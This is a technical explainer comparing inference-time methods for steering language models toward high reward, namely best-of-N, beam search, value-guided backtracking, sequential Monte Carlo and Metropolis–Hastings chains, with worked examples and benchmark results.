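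Win rate and average reward can rank the same procedure very differently. A procedure whose answers are slightly better than the base model's 99% of the time and disastrous the other 1% has a 99% win rate, although its average reward may be terrible. The proofs that best-of-$N$ is suboptimal rely on cases of this kind, where a few rare responses have a large effect on the average. Win rate is a reasonable measure for choosing between chat answers of similar value. When one bad answer can do far more harm than a good one does good, the average reward matters more, and the earlier criticism of best-of-$N$ still applies.

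Sriraman and Block add that the theoretical disadvantage hardly appeared in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where well-tuned best-of-$N$ mostly did better than the chi-squared version or needed fewer samples. According to both papers, best-of-$N$ gets worse when $N$ is too large. Finding the right $N$ requires a measure of quality other than the score being maximised, such as a set of questions with known answers or a sample of human judgments.

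## When is it better to sample by reward than to search for the highest reward?

A beam search can miss the best texts even if its scorer makes no errors. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a constructed problem. In a six-token version, each token is 0 or 1, and the base model gives all 64 texts the same probability. A text earns a reward of 1 if its first token and its last three tokens are all 0, 0.25 if its first token is 1, and 0 otherwise.

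The search scores each prefix by its exact average reward over the base model's completions. Up to the third token, a prefix that begins with 1 scores 0.25, because every completion earns that much. A prefix that begins with 0 scores 0.125, because one completion in eight ends in three 0s and earns 1. Of the eight three-token prefixes, the four that begin with 1 rank highest. A beam of width 4 or less therefore drops every prefix that could still earn 1, and ends with a reward of 0.25.

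Sampling does better with the same scores. Suppose the tilted distribution weights each text by its reward instead of by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that each text's probability is proportional to its reward. The four winning texts have a total weight of 4, and the 32 texts that begin with 1 have a total weight of 8. A sampled text therefore has a reward of 1 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The program can generate a sample in one pass. It picks 0 as the first token with probability 1/3, and in that case also picks 0 at the last three positions, because a 1 there would have a value of zero.

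The gap between beam search and sampling by reward grows with length, because in the general problem the smaller reward shrinks as the text gets longer. With 40 tokens, a beam of width 524,288 still fails and gets a reward of about 0.000002, while sampling by reward gets about a third on average. Best-of-$N$ would hardly help, since only one base-model response in two million gets a reward of 1.

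Rohatgi and colleagues note two limits of the example. The beam fails because its scores are average rewards over completions, which is what a value function learns from sampled completions. If each score were instead the reward of the best completion, even greedy decoding would find a text with the highest reward. On other problems, a beam that uses average values gets a higher reward than sampling does. For example, if every text beginning with 0 had a reward of 1 and every other text had a reward of 0.9, the beam would always get 1 and sampling would average 0.95.

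### How small errors build up

Real value functions are estimates, and their errors can bias token-by-token sampling. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the tokens are a, b and c, all equally likely, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. Correct steering would pick a and b equally often. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a, and exact for all others. The sampler then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, at every position.

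In a 100-token text, this bias raises the average number of a's from 50 to 52.4, a small increase compared with the standard deviation of 5. In a 10,000-token text, it raises the average from 5,000 to 5,238, and the standard deviation is only 50, so the bias would be obvious in almost any single text. Even at 100 tokens, though, the probability of a particular text can be far off. A text of 100 a's is about 105 times as likely as it should be, although no estimate is off by more than 10%.

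Value estimates can also be close to the true values but fail to steer because they don't yet reflect the latest token. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and correct steering would pick 1 about 73% of the time. A value function that ignores the last token of each prefix gives both next tokens the same score, so the program picks each half the time, as it would without steering. Yet every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. Something similar can happen in real text, where a finished sentence or line of algebra is easier to judge than an unfinished one.

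### Correcting mistakes by random backtracking

A late score is still useful if the program can go back. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, lets the program delete the last token at any step. From a prefix $s$, with estimated values $\hat V$, it chooses at random among these moves, in proportion to their weights:

$$\text{add token } v:\ \ p(v \mid s)\, \hat V(s \circ v), \qquad \text{delete the last token}:\ \ \hat V(s).$$

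With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to $V(s)$, so the program deletes a token half the time. In the example with late scores, it deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, so it keeps 1s more often even though the scores were uninformative when it first chose them.

The method corrects errors because, in the long run, the program adds a token $v$ to a prefix $s$ exactly as often as it deletes $v$ from $s \circ v$. Both happen at a rate proportional to $p(s \circ v)\hat V(s \circ v)$. A complete text $y$ connects only to the prefix one token shorter, so the program visits it in proportion to $p(y)\hat V(y)$. If $\hat V(y)$ is the true weight of the complete text, complete texts appear in the right proportions, however inaccurate the positive estimates for unfinished texts are. Those estimates affect only how long the process takes. Sinclair and Jerrum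 used such a random walk in 1989 to sample solutions to counting problems, and VGB generalises it.

The main guarantee assumes that the true weight of complete texts is available and that every other estimate is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true value. For texts of $H$ tokens, roughly $H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps then bring the output close to the tilted distribution. The program may stop at an unfinished text and need to restart, which raises the total to about $H^3$ steps, but a small modification reduces this to about $H^2$. A 100-token text then takes on the order of 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for ordinary sampling, and the steps must run one after another.

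Few trained value functions would keep every error within a limit. If only the average error is small, measured on texts from the tilted distribution, the guarantee requires about $H^5$ steps and is much weaker. It still rules out losing most good responses altogether, but a given response may be thousands of times less likely than it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the average error is small only on the base model's own texts, no algorithm that relies on these estimates alone can always sample well.

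The VGB experiments used small models and compared it mainly with token-by-token sampling from the same value function. When Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the correct distribution of lengths, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. It made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests or the number of distinct tests. In a synthetic task designed to produce late scores, VGB also found a correct text faster.

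Another test needed no trained value function. Qwen had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and the value of a legal prefix was a constant raised to the number of tokens still to come. Without backtracking, this is ordinary token masking. GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences from VGB to be more coherent than those from token masking across a wide range of constants. For speed, the program in these tests stopped at the first complete text it reached, which can bias the output, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the results.

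### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many prefixes in parallel, as a beam search does, but chooses the survivors at random. Statisticians developed it long before language models, for tasks such as tracking a robot's position, and they call the candidates particles. With $N$ particles, each round has three steps:

1. **Extend.** The base model samples the next token or chunk for each particle.
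2. **Weight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by $\hat V(\text{new prefix}) / \hat V(\text{old prefix})$.
3. **Resample.** It draws $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight, then makes all the weights equal.

Suppose four particles have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Resampling produces on average two copies of the first, one of the second and half a copy of each of the others. The two weakest each have a 41% chance of surviving, whereas a beam of width 2 would always drop both. In the six-token problem, SMC with four particles has about a 72% chance of still having a prefix that begins with 0 after the first resampling. A beam of width 4 always drops all such prefixes by the third token.

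Resampling adds randomness of its own, so many programs do it only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual test, which *Sampling for Quality* (2026) and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) both use, is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $N$, the number of particles, when all the weights are the same. For weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 it is 2.9. For weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 it is 1.06, so the four particles are little more useful than one. The program resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

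If the last round uses the true reward, the particles approximate the tilted distribution more closely as $N$ grows, and the prefix scores affect only how many particles are needed. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this to sentences that must contain a particular grammatical construction. Giving higher prefix scores to unfinished sentences that already contain words typical of the construction makes the weights less variable without changing the target distribution.

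*Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) lists the main uses of SMC with language models. Lew and colleagues (2023) introduced SMC steering, in which the user describes the wanted text with a probabilistic program, code that combines random choices with conditions on the result. Loula and colleagues (2025) used SMC to constrain both the syntax and the meaning of a text. Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to supply the prefix scores, called twists, so their method is called twisted SMC. An ideal twist is the value function $V$. Puri and colleagues (2025) applied SMC to mathematical reasoning and scored the particles with a process reward model.

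### What determines the number of particles

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a limit on how far the output of SMC can be from the tilted distribution. They measure the distance by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It is at most

$$H \sqrt{\frac{C\,(1 + \chi^2)}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which correct steering raises the probability of a single token, and $\chi^2$ is a chi-squared divergence that measures the errors in the prefix scores. For 100 tokens, $C = 2$ and exact scores, the bound is uninformative until $N$ exceeds 20,000, far more particles than anyone uses. It is more useful as a guide to what matters, namely accurate prefix scores and a base model that already gives good tokens a reasonable probability. With enough hardware to run the particles in parallel,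 the waiting time grows in proportion to $H$, while VGB needs about $H^2$ steps in sequence.

SMC can also use more particles than necessary. Even with exact values, the number it needs grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{H}$, whereas token-by-token sampling needs only one prefix. This is because standard SMC extends prefixes without using the scores and corrects the result only afterwards. Golowich and colleagues fix this with a version that accepts or rejects each extension according to its score. With inexact values, however, any method that doesn't look ahead needs more particles as texts get longer.

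To test the theory, they had a model answer under one prompt and used SMC to imitate its answers under a different prompt. This let them control both quantities in the bound, and both predicted the sampling error well. They then ran each method 100 times on every MATH-500 problem. SMC was right more often than best-of-32 on most problems, which strengthens a finding by Puri and colleagues that it does better on average.

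However, the theory didn't predict accuracy on these problems. Accuracy was often higher when the prefix scores were further from their ideal values, as measured by an estimate of $\chi^2$. So SMC beat best-of-$N$, but probably not because its output matched the tilted distribution more closely. Golowich and colleagues leave the explanation open.

### When all the particles share one ancestor

Copying strong particles reduces variety. Even if 32 particles have equal weights, drawing 32 with replacement leaves out about 12 of them by chance. If this happens in every round, all the particles descend from a single one after about 60 rounds on average, so they share the same opening text. Majority voting over them then means little, because they may all repeat the same early mistake.

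Better resampling schemes avoid some of this loss. *Keep the Lineages Alive* lists several, including systematic resampling, which gives each particle its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. Every particle survives if the weights are equal, but when one particle has almost all the weight, no scheme can preserve the others without distorting the proportions.

*Sampling for Quality* restores variety after resampling by changing the copies. The program proposes a different version of a particle's text and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for making random changes while preserving a chosen distribution. The same rule can also replace particles altogether.

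### A chain of complete responses

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe QAlign, which applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to complete responses. An ordinary reward model is therefore enough, with no need to score prefixes. The program starts with one response $y$ from the base model and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a random position in $y$ and deletes everything from there on.
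2. The base model writes a new ending, which gives a new response $y'$.
3. The program moves to $y'$ with the probability below, and otherwise stays at $y$.

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(r(y') - r(y))/\beta}\, \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

The length ratio corrects for the fact that a given cutting point is less likely in a longer text. The base model's probabilities cancel because it writes the new endings itself. For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, the current response has 200 tokens and a reward of 2, and the new one has 250 tokens and a reward of 1.5. The program accepts the new response with probability $0.61 \times 0.8$, or 49%. It would always accept a new response with the same length and a reward of 2.5.

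As the chain gets longer, the responses it visits approach the tilted distribution for the chosen $\beta$. The program then chooses among them by majority vote or, for open-ended tasks, by minimum Bayes risk decoding. Lengthening the chain doesn't change the target distribution, but increasing $N$ in best-of-$N$ does. Faria and Smith estimate that, if rewards are normally distributed, best-of-$N$ behaves roughly like a tilted distribution whose $\beta$ shrinks as $N$ grows. By their formula, $\beta$ is about 0.62 standard deviations of the reward for $N = 16$ and 0.32 for $N = 1{,}024$. Increasing $N$ therefore makes the selection depend more on the reward model, regardless of how accurate the model is.

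This difference appeared on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and a reward model trained for mathematics. Best-of-$N$ had a lower error rate than QAlign at smaller budgets, but its error rate rose again at large budgets, while QAlign's kept falling. A broader test used Tülu 3 8B before its preference training, a general reward model, and 1,024 responses per question. The last column instead uses the version of the model that its developers trained with DPO. All figures are percentages.

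| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Vote weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

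Best-of-$N$ is better than its low scores suggest, because it began to get worse well before 1,024 responses, and a user could choose a smaller $N$. QAlign also benefits from voting, which best-of-$N$ doesn't use. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison, since it targets the same tilted distribution using independent responses. QAlign beat it by 3.3 points on average even without IFEval, where the weighted vote did unusually badly. QAlign and the DPO model nearly tie. QAlign has the higher average because of MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, but is slightly behind on the other three benchmarks.

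The chain can be slow to move between different kinds of answer, as Faria and Smith acknowledge, because successive responses share everything before the cut. In a 200-token response, only one proposal in 200 replaces the first token, so a chain of 1,024 steps tries a completely new response about five times. If a good answer needs a different opening, the chain may not find it. A single chain also can't run its steps in parallel. Faria and Smith chose $\beta$ so that about half of the proposals were accepted, which keeps the chain moving but doesn't reflect how much a user should trust the reward.

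### Beam search and random selection compared

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared beam search with several kinds of sampling on the same problems and with the same scorers. Their own method, VGSC, uses two scores for each reasoning step: the probability $c$ that the step is correct, and the probability $f$ that the solution will end in the right answer. The base model proposes a step, and the program accepts it with probability

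$$w = (c f)^{\alpha}.$$

If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it chooses one of them with probability proportional to $w/(1-w)$. It writes five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the scores affect the method's choices. Suppose two proposals both have $c = 0.9$, but one has $f = 0.8$ and the other has $f = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$, their acceptance probabilities are 72% and 45%. With $\alpha = 10$, they are 3.7% and 0.03%, so the program usually rejects both, but if it has to choose between them, it is more than 100 times as likely to pick the one with the higher $f$.

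In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B solved problems from five benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model supplied $c$, and a further-trained version of it supplied $f$. The voting methods used 25 solutions, twisted SMC used 25 particles, and the beam searches kept five prefixes with five continuations each.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | Average of five | Tokens per MATH problem |
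|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 38.7% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Weighted vote | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, $c$ | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, $f$ | 80.1% | 43.8% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Beam search, $f$, then vote | 79.0% | 43.8% | 66.6% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Twisted SMC | 78.7% | 42.4% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 15,045 |
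| VGSC, $\alpha = 1$ | 80.1% | 43.3% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| VGSC, $\alpha = 10$ | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

VGSC did best, but the table gives little support for sampling in strict proportion to reward. Twisted SMC, which targets the tilted distribution most directly, did worse than both beam searches that used $f$. VGSC with $\alpha = 1$, the setting most faithful to that distribution, also did worse than a beam search followed by a vote. The best VGSC setting weights the scorers heavily and often comes close to picking the highest-scoring of five proposals.

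Using two scores explains only a little of VGSC's lead over the beam search. When the beam search with voting ranked candidates by $cf$, it averaged 60.8%, still 2.3 points below VGSC with $\alpha = 10$. One remaining difference is that VGSC generates its five solutions independently, so a scoring mistake in one can't displace the others.

Fadeeva and colleagues raised the budget, meaning both the number of solutions and the number of proposals per step, from 1 to 8. They used a process reward model trained on solutions to MATH training problems, so among the benchmarks only MATH resembled its training data. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, but its accuracy fell at larger budgets on OlympiadBench and ScienceQA. With $c$ as the score, the decline began at a budget of about five on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA. VGSC stayed among the best methods at nearly all budgets.

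We would expect this if beam search exploits errors in the score and those errors are larger on unfamiliar problems. Each test used only 100 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the exact turning points are uncertain. In a separate test with random noise added to the scores, VGSC again lost less accuracy than beam search on ScienceQA.

### When only the best answer counts

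A draw from exactly the right distribution can still be a poor answer. In the six-token problem, sampling returns a text with a reward of only 0.25 two times out of three. A user who trusts the score should therefore draw several texts and keep the best. Four draws from the tilted distribution include a text with a reward of 1 about 80% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a similar result for VGB when the reward is either 0 or 1. The best of $N$ VGB outputs nearly matches the average reward of the tilted distribution if $N$ grows in proportion to the length of the text.

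The choice between sampling and maximising matters much less when the reward comes from a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs. If a text has weight 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, drawing responses from the base model until one passes gives an exact sample from the tilted distribution. That sample also has the highest possible reward. For a user who needs one correct proof, the best method is whichever finds one with the least computation, even if it doesn't preserve the proportions between different proofs. The proportions matter when the user wants many different correct texts, such as a varied set of test cases for a program.
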